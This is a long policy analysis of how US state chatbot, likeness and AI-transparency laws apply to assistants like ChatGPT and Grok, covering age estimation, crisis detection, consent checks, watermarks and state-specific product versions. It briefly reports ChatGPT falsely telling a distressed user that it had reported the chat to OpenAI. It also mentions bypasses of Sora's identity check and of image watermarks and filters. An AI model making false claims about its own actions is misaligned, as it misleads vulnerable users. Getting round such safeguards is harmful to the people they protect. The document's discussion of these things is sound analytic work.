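A condition in a sale order would bind the buyer even in states with no chatbot law. It would apply to a frontier developer that bought the business, but not to competitors. The filing also suggests that attorneys general won't accept a voluntary safeguard in place of a legal duty, which is relevant to OpenAI's reply that it already has parental controls.

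### Whether the states needed chatbot laws

The legal theory in the suits against OpenAI predates state companion chatbot laws. It goes back to the 2023 suits against Meta, when no state had such a law, and six of the nine states that sued OpenAI had none. The overlap in the table is therefore unlikely to mean that duties written for companion apps are becoming general duties for every assistant.

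The evidence better supports the view that states could sue without those laws. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy group EPIC, says that "No law has an AI exemption." It is less clear that states would win, because as of early December 2026 no court was known to have ruled on whether ChatGPT's design is unfair or its marketing deceptive. A state can win under a chatbot law by showing that a company had no crisis protocol, but under a general consumer-protection law it must also persuade a judge that operating without one is unfair.

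Chatbot laws could matter more in consumer-protection suits from 2027, when Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska can start enforcing theirs. An attorney general could add a claim under the chatbot law, or argue that breaching it violates public policy. Washington's attorney general will enforce that state's chatbot law, HB 2225, through its consumer-protection act.

The suits may also influence statutes. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) that Florida's complaint shows lawmakers which chatbot behavior they might prohibit, whether or not the state wins.

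## How chatbot duties are built into an assistant

OpenAI has built versions of most of the safeguards that the chatbot laws require, whether or not those laws cover ChatGPT. It has described these safeguards in posts since August 2025, and outside testers have checked some of them.

A company can meet a legal duty by changing the model, the product around it, or its own policies. It can train the model to respond differently, often to match a published description of how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. It can add to the product timers, parental settings or classifiers, which are programs that sort messages or users into categories. It can also change policies such as who may open an account and when staff may read a conversation. Training is less predictable than a timer, which works the same way every time, because a trained model only tends to behave as its developer intended.

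A model's output can also contradict what the product can do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the chats of a man named Brooks, who spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion. Adler found that ChatGPT's replies had repeatedly included false statements that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), though it had no way to send a report.

### Notices and reminders

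Telling users that a chatbot is AI is the easiest duty to meet, because a permanent line of text on the screen is enough. California and Oregon require the notice only where a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human. Judging that for each conversation would take a classifier, so it is simpler to show everyone the notice. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests showing it even to users who probably don't need it, because customers can sue.

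The laws don't specify exactly how companies should time reminders. Suppose a 16-year-old Californian chats from four until six, stops for dinner, and chats again from half past six until eight. If the break resets the count, she never reaches the three hours that trigger a reminder. If the company adds the sessions together, the reminder is due at half past seven. Gluck points out that California's law doesn't define "continuing" use or say how long a pause must be to reset the count. She also thinks some companies may adopt Washington's hourly reminder for all users, to avoid timing them differently by age.

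Washington also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, even when the user asks. Meeting this requirement takes training, and probably a classifier that checks replies before the user sees them, because a timer can't control what the chatbot says. Role-play is the obvious weak point. If a user asks the assistant to play a human detective and then asks the detective whether he is human, an answer in character conflicts with the notice that the chatbot is not human.

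ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks in very long sessions by August 2025. According to *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI made these reminders more frequent for teenagers in July 2026, but it didn't give the interval. ChatGPT's introductory screens for teenagers say that it may suggest a break "when helpful". SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours for known minors, whether or not a break would be helpful.

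### Estimating a user's age

Most of the rules on minors depend on what the company knows or believes about a user's age, and children often lie about it when they sign up. OpenAI therefore uses a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists inputs including how long the account has existed, what time of day the user is active, and the age they gave. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers.

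An adult who ends up there by mistake can stay or prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age.

OpenAI's age estimates misclassify both minors and adults. The system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2026. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were stuck in the version for teenagers. Unless the estimates improve, OpenAI can identify more minors only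 by asking more adults to scan their faces.

For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT accounts registered as adults. Over many days, the accounts never switched to the version for teenagers, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

That result could be legally awkward in Washington, where the law doesn't require companies to check ages and doesn't define what it means to know that a user is a minor. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a broad reading could cover minors who mention their age in a chat. A plaintiff would then have a transcript in which the company's own product responds to a child's age. OpenAI could answer that a model's reply doesn't mean anyone at the company knew. That answer is weaker under Oregon's law, which also applies if the company has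 reason to believe the user is a minor.

Estimating users' ages can also create duties, because a company whose software has classed a user as a minor can hardly deny having reason to believe the user is one. A law like SB 243, which covers only known minors, therefore gives companies some incentive not to estimate ages. California's SB 1119 removes that incentive by requiring companies to determine users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. OpenAI's current age estimates may not be enough under SB 1119, which relies on age signals from phones and app stores.

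A company can instead bar minors, as Character.AI did and as Anthropic does in its terms for Claude, but enforcing the ban still depends on finding the children who claim to be adults.

### Detecting a crisis

California, New York, Oregon and Washington all require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A working system has to detect such thoughts in a message, then show a crisis line and keep the rest of the reply safe. California also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, which ZwillGen takes to mean that simple keyword filtering won't be enough. A keyword filter would flag a student's essay on suicide prevention and miss a user who writes that nobody will have to put up with her after Friday.

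According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to steer the user toward help. Classifiers block replies that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors. In the United States, ChatGPT refers people to the 988 crisis line. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that show acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said those models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

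The August 2025 post also acknowledged two weaknesses. Classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and the model's safety training could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might offer a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates its safety rules many messages later.

In May 2026, OpenAI tried to fix a related problem with safety summaries, short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time so that it can recognize a user in danger in a later chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in the company's suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. It gives no starting level, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails.

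OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. The clinicians who rated answers on mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure compliance.

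Results from outside testing are worse. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for children, a year after Common Sense Media (2025) rated it "high risk." AI developers partly fund the institute, which says they have no control over the results.

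Missing a quarter of referrals might not violate SB 243. Some of the misses involved conditions other than suicide and self-harm, and the law doesn't cover those other conditions. For the rest, the wording somewhat favors the company. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), forbids a chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" that includes referrals. As in the earlier example of the broken protocol, the two sides would dispute whether a company is maintaining a protocol that often fails.

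Some of OpenAI's safeguards involve another person as well as a referral. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who can name a friend or relative. When the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A trained reviewer then looks at the case, ideally within an hour, and the contact may get a short message that includes none of the chat. OpenAI notifies the police about imminent threats to others, according to *Our commitment to community safety*. In August 2025, the company said that it did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

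The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parental alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. A parent would probably expect the reverse, since a sudden statement of intent most needs a quick response. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed how often alerts are missed and how long they take to arrive among the unknowns when the feature launched.

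### The cost of false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The following example shows the scale for ChatGPT, and it rests on four assumptions:

- ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, the total that OpenAI gave in September 2026.
- In a given week, 0.15% of them have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is OpenAI's estimate from October 2025, and no newer one is known.
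- The detector catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are hypothetical.
- The detector makes one decision per user per week.

| | People per week |
|---|---|
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | 1.8 million |
| Correctly flagged | 1.62 million |
| Missed | 180,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 11.98 million |
| All flagged | 13.6 million |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 12% |

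There are so many false alarms because nearly 1.2 billion people are not at risk, and a 1% false-alarm rate flags nearly 12 million of them. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would reduce total flags to about 2.8 million, and 57% of them would be correct. In its post, OpenAI compares the problem to screening for rare diseases and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. The 0.15% figure is also uncertain because it comes from OpenAI's own imperfect detection.

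The 12% depends on the share of users who are at risk, not on how many users there are. If 1.5% of the people on a specialized companion app were at risk, about 58% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The share is lower on a general assistant, where far more people want help with things like spreadsheets than are in crisis. A duty that legislators wrote with companion apps in mind therefore produces more false alarms per real case when it applies to ChatGPT.

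False alarms are tolerable for crisis referrals. An untroubled user who sees a crisis line loses a few seconds, so a company can set its detector to be very sensitive. Break reminders that run on a timer don't need a detector. If a company sent them only to users it flagged, most would go to people who were fine, so it might as well send them to everyone.

At these rates, alerts to parents, friends or the police would include more than seven false alarms for each real case, and each false alarm could give a parent untrue and private information about a child. Human reviewers can filter out the mistakes, but they have to read the conversations to do so. OpenAI would need about 28,000 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each of 13.6 million flags, and most of the chats they read would belong to people who weren't in danger.

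OpenAI avoids most of that work because it sends alerts only for users who have a linked parent or a named contact, and only when a case looks serious. Even so, its review team, "a tiny group", can't keep up, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

### Romance and attachment

Rules on sexual and romantic content for minors depend more on the model than on the product. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 are stricter than SB 243's and closer to Oregon's ban on simulated romance and California's SB 1119. The Model Spec prohibits first-person sexual role-play even when it isn't graphic, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

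In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play but still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person. Refusing such role-play is easier to train than limiting friendliness, because a request for a sex scene is usually obvious from one message, whereas most users want friendliness and it becomes a problem only gradually.

The refusals also depend on the age estimate, since a 14-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the adult rules. This will matter more if OpenAI launches its planned "adult mode", which would allow erotic text. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, and the company postponed it indefinitely in March, according to The Decoder.

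Limits on engagement techniques involve both the model and the product. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version the state's House passed, lists eight techniques. One is asking a minor to spend money to keep up the relationship, which a company can prevent by not offering such purchases. Another is encouraging minors to keep secrets from their parents, which a classifier could probably spot in a single reply. "Excessive praise" is much harder to detect, because a compliment that is harmless once may be manipulative after three weeks of nightly compliments, and a system that checks one message at a time would miss the pattern.

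An early draft of SB 243 would have limited rewards at unpredictable intervals and any encouragement of "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to LegiPlex. The final law dropped both limits. The quoted wording might have covered a general assistant's offer to turn an essay outline into a full draft.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It scored its updated model at 97% on difficult conversations of this kind, up from 50%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that a lab at MIT found the new model much better in simulated mental health crises but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

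### Counting referrals

California's yearly reports on crisis referrals begin in July 2027 and cover the previous calendar year, so a company that expects to file one needed to start counting referrals in January 2026.

Companies can easily count referrals if the product shows a fixed panel, as ChatGPT does with a message headed "Help is available", because software can log each display. Counting is harder if the model writes the hotline number into its reply, since nothing marks that sentence as a referral. The reporting duty therefore gives companies a small reason to build referrals into the product as well as the model.

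The total won't show whether the system works. In the example above, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the number of people flagged by about 80% without missing any more real cases. A company that let its detector deteriorate could report a similar drop. SB 243 doesn't require companies to report missed cases or false alarms, which a reader would need to tell the improvement from the decline.

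OpenAI has begun to publish some figures voluntarily. It had released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT by October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). It plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

### Whether the laws caused the safeguards

| Date | Safeguard in ChatGPT | Laws and suits at the time |
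|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Training against self-harm instructions | No state companion chatbot law |
| August 2025 | Break reminders in place; parental controls announced | Adam Raine's parents sue; SB 243 pending |
| September 2025 | Parental controls launch | Federal Trade Commission questions AI companies |
| October 2025 | Model update on distress | California's governor signs SB 243 |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | SB 243 takes effect |
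| May 2026 | Trusted Contact and safety summaries | Injury suits grouped in California |
| July 2026 | More frequent breaks for teenagers | Florida had sued in June |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | SB 1119 pending; signed in September |

Break reminders, the oldest safeguard, came before any of the laws. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested them after a study with MIT, published in March 2025, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small, and OpenAI did not pursue the idea until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

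Lawsuits are a more likely cause of the parental controls than SB 243, which was still pending when OpenAI promised the controls and doesn't require them. OpenAI's post promising them has the same date as the Raine suit and refers to "recent heartbreaking cases".

SB 243 probably did not prompt OpenAI to introduce age prediction in ChatGPT, even though the rollout began three weeks after the law took effect, because the law gives companies some incentive not to identify minors. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort users by age, since it wanted to offer adults erotic content (*OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*). *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) notes seven lawsuits over psychological harm from the year before.

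ChatGPT for Teens is the most plausible example of the statutes affecting an assistant. Its break reminders, cues that ChatGPT is AI and rule against implying consciousness all resemble duties in the California, Oregon or Washington laws. OpenAI could have been preparing for laws due to take effect in 2027, or trying to persuade legislators that they needn't go further. But the announcement doesn't mention the one-hour limit or the default ban on lasting memory that SB 1119 requires for children.

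OpenAI's posts on age prediction, Trusted Contact, safety summaries and ChatGPT for Teens cite no state chatbot law. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the laws didn't influence these features, because a company that announced a feature as compliance with SB 243 would be conceding that its assistant is a companion chatbot, and a plaintiff would quote the announcement in court. OpenAI will face a similar choice in July 2027, when it must either file a referral report with California or take the position that SB 243 doesn't cover ChatGPT.

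## Controls on faces, voices and nude images, and separate versions by state

ChatGPT has to assess the person typing to detect a suicidal user. Preventing fake nudes and cloned voices is harder in one respect, because the person at risk is usually someone else, who may never have used the product. Companies therefore need either that person's permission or a rule that doesn't depend on it.

### Asking the person first

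A company can limit a product to depicting people who have signed up for it. OpenAI did this with Sora, the video app it launched in September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves moving their heads and reading out numbers, so that OpenAI could check that a live person was offering their own face and voice. They then chose who could use their likeness: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could withdraw permission later and remove videos that showed them.

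This opt-in rule covered only living people. Users could make videos of dead public figures, and in October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected. California's AB 1836 instead requires the estate's permission first.

Identity checks can also fail. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and so has a commercial interest in such findings, said it got past Sora's check within a day of the launch by impersonating well-known people.

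Many services ask for much less than Sora did. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, tried six voice-cloning services in 2025. On four, including Lovo, its researchers cloned a voice from publicly available audio after doing little more than ticking a box to say they had the right. Nudification apps are worse. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites a study, which RAINN gave to legislators, in which fewer than half of the apps asked about consent.

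A tick box asking users to confirm they have permission won't stop those who lie, but it may help the company in court. Liability under Tennessee's tool clause requires knowledge that the use was unauthorized, and a user's false assurance is some evidence that the company didn't know. The company can also sue the user for breaking its terms.

Some checks identify the user but don't establish whether the person pictured consented. In January 2026, xAI limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers so that it could hold people who misused the Grok account accountable, according to the Associated Press report on PBS. A payment card can help the police find whoever uploaded a photograph.

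### Lists, filters and fingerprints

Companies can also keep lists of people their products won't imitate. In 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a tool that clones a voice from a 15-second sample, and recommended a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It took a looser approach to images in March 2025, when it let ChatGPT users depict adult public figures and gave those figures a way to opt out.

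A list of names can protect politicians and singers, whom a company can identify in advance, but not a user's classmate. It also misses requests that describe a singer without naming him or that include his photograph. To catch the photograph, the company would have to measure the face in every upload and compare it with the faces of people on the list. Illinois's biometric privacy law requires a company to get written permission before it collects a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless. Face matching that helps a company comply with one state's likeness law could therefore expose it to claims in Illinois.

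Filters can act on the typed request, the uploaded picture or the finished output. Checking the request saves computing power because the company can refuse before generating anything, but users can reword a request or reach the same result through several innocent-looking edits. Checking the finished picture avoids that problem, but the filter may mistake a medical diagram or a Renaissance painting for a forbidden image.

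OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a classifier that checks the voice in ChatGPT's audio output. Voice mode is supposed to use only a few preset voices, so the classifier compares the audio with the preset voice and stops the conversation if they differ. In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its flags in English were correct. It works well partly because it doesn't have to identify whose voice the model is using instead.

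The same approach is possible for images. A rule against all realistic nudity is much easier to enforce than a rule against nudity without consent, because it requires no judgment about who is in the picture or what they agreed to. But it also blocks many lawful pictures.

A company can also fingerprint the files it removes and block later uploads that match. One kind of fingerprint, a cryptographic hash, is computed from the file's exact contents, so changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Another kind, a perceptual hash, summarizes how the picture looks, so it still matches after resizing and some cropping but occasionally matches a different picture.

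The choice of fingerprinting technique would matter under the NO FAKES Act, the pending federal bill on digital replicas. The introduced text, the U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), lets a service choose its own technique but requires a fingerprint to make it "effectively certain" that the service won't mistake one piece of material for another. That degree of certainty favors exact matching, which is the easiest kind to evade.

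Neither kind of hash matches a new picture of the same person, so hashes help a site that hosts uploads far more than an assistant that makes a new file for every request. The usual defense against child sexual abuse images has the same weakness because it relies on databases of known files. By June 2025, the national clearinghouse for such images had received more than 440,000 reports flagging material made with generative AI, according to Minnesota's brief.

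### Why a picture doesn't show consent

Jessica Guistolise, one of the three women who testified for Minnesota's nudification bill, said that a close friend took a family photograph from her private Facebook account and used AI to make pornographic images and videos of her. A filter could not detect from such a file that the uploader lacked permission, because the file would look the same if she had uploaded it herself.

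The NO FAKES Act would also make a license for a living adult's digital replica valid only if it is in writing, is signed by the person or a representative, and describes the intended uses with reasonable specificity. Tapping "everyone" in an app probably doesn't describe any uses. An adult's license could last at most ten years. A child's could last at most five and would need a court's approval. Licenses under a union contract that covers digital replicas would be exempt from these rules.

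Under the bill, a singer could license the right to their likeness exclusively to a record label, and the label's permission might then matter more than the singer's. The Copyright Office would keep a public directory of registered rights to dead people's likenesses, which a company could load into its blocklist. But heirs wouldn't have to register during the first ten years after a death, so a name's absence from the directory wouldn't show that the likeness is free to use.

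Identity is also hard to judge. Minnesota's nudification law covers a person if anyone could recognize them. A filter can look for a face, but a sister may recognize a body by a tattoo or the kitchen in the background, even if the face isn't shown. A company can face a claim over a resemblance even when it has obtained consent. David Greene claims that a NotebookLM voice is his, while Google says it hired a professional actor for it. The actor's agreement doesn't resolve the claim that listeners hear Greene.

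Minnesota's law has no consent exception, so a filter built for it doesn't need to check whether the person pictured consented. It still has to determine whether the edited picture shows an intimate part that the original did not, and the company sees only what the user uploads. If a man crops his own beach photograph at the shoulders and asks the model to fill in the rest, a cautious filter would refuse him, even though the original showed his bare chest. Refusing every edit that shows more skin than the upload is a simple rule, but most of its mistakes would affect people with harmless requests.

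### Signed labels and hidden watermarks

Provenance marks record where a file came from. The best-known system for signed labels is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. When a model makes a picture, the software writes a short record of the tool and any edits, adds a hash of the picture, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the hash, which won't match if someone has changed the picture since it was signed.

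A valid C2PA label is good evidence of which company's software signed the file. Screenshots drop the label and many websites remove it when they process an upload, so its absence is very weak evidence of where a file came from. The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 by posting a labeled Sora video on eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it did so in the description.

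Watermarks are harder to lose because they are part of the picture. Google's SynthID slightly changes pixels across the whole image in a way that people can't see but a trained detector can. Google designed the pattern to survive cropping, compression and color filters. By October 2025 the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, so it can apply the system at scale, but that count doesn't measure how often the detector is right.

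Determined users can defeat many watermarks. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked a range of published schemes without access to their detectors, and detection of the most resistant kind of watermark fell to 43%. A SynthID detector also finds only SynthID marks, so a picture that tests negative may still have come from another company's model.

Neither system shows whether anyone consented. A voter may be less likely to believe a campaign video with an AI label, but a label does much less to help a person shown in a fake nude, for whom the mark is mainly useful for tracing the picture.

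### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942 (2024), requires hidden marks. It covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than a million monthly users. Because it applies to the maker of the system, it binds frontier developers more directly than most chatbot statutes do. AB 853 (2025) moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

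As far as is feasible and reasonable, every image, video or sound recording from a covered system must contain a hidden disclosure of the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The company must also give users the option of adding a visible label, and offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system made a particular file. The marking rules don't apply to text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so one continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year.

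Each company's detection tool has to recognize only that company's output. A woman who finds a suspicious picture of herself might have to try OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's tools, and none of them would detect a picture from a small undressing app. The tools are also not allowed to reveal personal information about whoever made the file. But the developer could match the unique identifier to its records if a court ordered it to, which could help the many victims who never learn who made the pictures.

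SB 942 requires the hidden mark to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, "to the extent technically feasible". Research like *UnMarker* makes it unclear how durable the mark must be. A developer could argue that no mark resists a skilled attacker, and the state could reply that a plain metadata label, which a screenshot removes, is well short of what companies can do.

AB 853 also requires large platforms, from January 2027, to look for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it. Google and xAI will have duties under both parts of the Act, because Google owns YouTube and xAI shares an owner with X. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer provenance labels on new devices.

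OpenAI was already adding C2PA labels to its images in February 2024, seven months before the governor signed SB 942, and Google introduced SynthID in 2023. The law can't have caused either, but it may keep companies from dropping them.

### Grok's Minnesota version

Better evidence that a state law changed a general-purpose product comes from Minnesota, where xAI restricted Grok because of the nudification ban. According to xAI's court papers, as reported by eWeek, the company disabled nudification for users in the state and added Minnesota-specific restrictions to its image tool, Grok Imagine. xAI also reported that moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users rose by more than 10%.

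That last figure is difficult to interpret without a baseline. If Minnesotans sent 50,000 editing prompts a week and Grok had been blocking 5% of them, a relative rise of 10% would mean 250 more blocked prompts, while a rise of ten percentage points would mean 5,000 more. The figure also doesn't separate forbidden pictures from the lawful ones that xAI says the law suppresses, and xAI has a reason to show that the law is burdensome.

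xAI's policies already banned nudifying real people, so it is a little odd that the company had much to disable. In January, after a global backlash, it had also said it would stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The Associated Press reported that this rule applied to all users and that xAI would separately block content by location where local law forbade it, but Fortune (2026) describes the editing block itself as applying only where such edits are illegal. The January statement was about the Grok account, which may explain why Grok Imagine still needed changes after Minnesota's law took effect.

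Minnesota used the new version against xAI in court. An xAI executive had said in a sworn declaration that the company could switch off the feature selectively, so the state argued that any loss was minor. It also argued that banning one feature and leaving the rest of the product alone is a narrow measure that can survive strict scrutiny. Judge Frank also considered the changes. xAI had warned that they could cause it to lose money and users, but he found that it hadn't shown such losses were likely soon.

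Other developers face the same choice between complying while their suit is pending, which weakens their claim to need emergency relief, and risking $500,000 per picture. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features in Minnesota because it feared fines. The Eighth Circuit's October 2 injunction left xAI free to restore them, but it isn't publicly known whether it did.

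### One state or the whole country

A company that wants to comply with one state's law can restrict a feature in that state or nationwide. If it restricts the feature nationwide, it loses the revenue from the other 49 states and the goodwill of customers who used the feature lawfully. A separate version for the state preserves that revenue, but the company has to build and maintain it and pay for mistakes about where users are.

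This example uses invented figures for a law like Minnesota's. The feature earns $10 million a year outside the state, and a separate version costs $2 million a year to run. Minnesotans request 10,000 forbidden pictures a year. The company's filter makes no errors where it operates, but the company wrongly places 1% of those requests in another state and so delivers 100 of the pictures.

| Average penalty per picture | Yearly cost of a Minnesota-only version | Yearly cost of a national rule |
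|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| $500,000 (the maximum) | $52 million | $10 million |

The company would choose the state version if it expected lenient judges, and the national rule if it expected penalties near the maximum. The break-even penalty is $80,000 per picture. A feature that earned only $1 million elsewhere wouldn't be worth a separate version at any penalty.

The table omits the cost of suits by Minnesotans over pictures that strangers made in other states. To avoid those suits, a company would need to know where the person in each picture lives, which is even less practical than knowing whether that person consented. This makes a national rule more attractive than Minnesota's size alone would suggest.

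Errors in detecting a user's state are common enough to matter. Looking up the user's internet address is the cheapest method, but phone networks sometimes route traffic through other states, and a virtual private network (VPN) lets users appear to be elsewhere. When the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025 over an age-verification law, some people outside the state also lost access. Sports-betting apps enforce state lines more strictly by requiring the phone's own location. An assistant could do the same, but it would have to ask all its American users for their precise location to find the fewer than 2% who live in Minnesota.

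Large companies have long varied their products by state, often to avoid laws on facial data. In 2018 Google's Arts & Culture app matched people's selfies to paintings everywhere in the US except Illinois and Texas, which regulate the collection of face scans. Meta switched off some camera effects in the same two states in 2022.

Microsoft made the opposite choice in 2019, when it promised to extend the main rights in California's new privacy law to customers throughout the US. Its announcement named the statute, so the link between the law and the company's policy is much clearer than it is for most AI safeguards. A national rule suits privacy rights because a company needs one system for finding and deleting customers' data anyway. It also suits hidden watermarks on images, because once Google has built one into its image generator, removing it for users outside California would be extra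 work with no obvious benefit.

xAI did both. Its January rule on revealing clothing applied to everyone, by the Associated Press's account, while the changes it made after the nudification ban took effect covered only Minnesota. The difference probably reflects how far Minnesota's law goes. Few customers would openly defend undressing strangers, so the company lost little by forbidding it everywhere, but the Minnesota ban also covers shirtless politicians and adults who want altered pictures of themselves.

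### When other businesses use the model

A state-specific version is harder to maintain when the developer sells its model to other companies. Suppose a photo-editing startup in Virginia sends its customers' requests to a frontier developer's image model. The requests come from the startup's servers, so the developer sees a Virginia address even when the customer is in Duluth, Minnesota. The developer could require the startup to report each customer's state, require it to block Minnesotans, or apply the Minnesota rule to every business customer. The last option is the simplest, but it would also restrict people in other states.

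Most developers start with a usage policy, which business customers accept as part of their contract. xAI's policy forbids nudifying real people or placing someone's likeness in a sexual setting. OpenAI's forbids using a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. These policies apply in every state and are sometimes stricter than local law, but only the developer can enforce them, usually by closing an account.

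A developer often can't see what its customers do. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, warned investors in its stock-market filing that it may lack insight into, or control over, how third parties use its AI. Minnesota quoted this passage in its brief. The warning is fair when a customer combines the model with other software, but less so when the model runs on xAI's own servers, where the company can inspect every picture before returning it. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses, including claims over Grok's images.

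Contracts also determine who pays when somebody sues. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise business customers some protection against intellectual property claims over their models' output. This protection, called an indemnity, usually lapses if the customer turned off the safety filters or set out to copy somebody's work. In return, the customer typically promises to cover claims that arise from its own application or from its violations of the usage policy.

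It is unclear whether an indemnity like this covers a singer's claim over a cloned voice. Lawyers often class the right of publicity as intellectual property, but a contract may define it as patents, copyrights and trademarks without mentioning likeness. Customers who sell voice or video features should check the definition. Nudification claims fall outside almost any such definition, so a startup would have to negotiate separate protection or bear the loss.

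An indemnity doesn't stop a state from pursuing the developer. If Minnesota won a penalty against a frontier developer over a startup's app, the developer could ask the startup to repay it, but the startup might have no money. When Lovo went bankrupt, for example, its assets came to less than half of Minnesota's maximum penalty for one picture. Large suppliers therefore have good reason to prefer filters they run themselves over promises from small customers.

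SB 942 goes further and requires a covered company that licenses its system to bind the customer by contract to keep the system's ability to add the disclosures. If the company learns that the customer has removed that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the customer must then stop using the system. The statute thus requires frontier developers to police their customers, and a startup customer far below the million-user threshold ends up with much the same duty to mark images.

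### Models that anyone can download

These controls depend on the developer running the model itself. When a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), people can run copies on their own computers, where the developer can't check requests, close accounts or tell which state a user is in.

Stability AI released its early Stable Diffusion image models with a nudity filter and a watermark as separate pieces of code, and users could delete both with small edits. In late 2022 the company tried a more durable method, removing sexual images from the training data of a new version. Many users complained and kept using the older version, which it couldn't withdraw.

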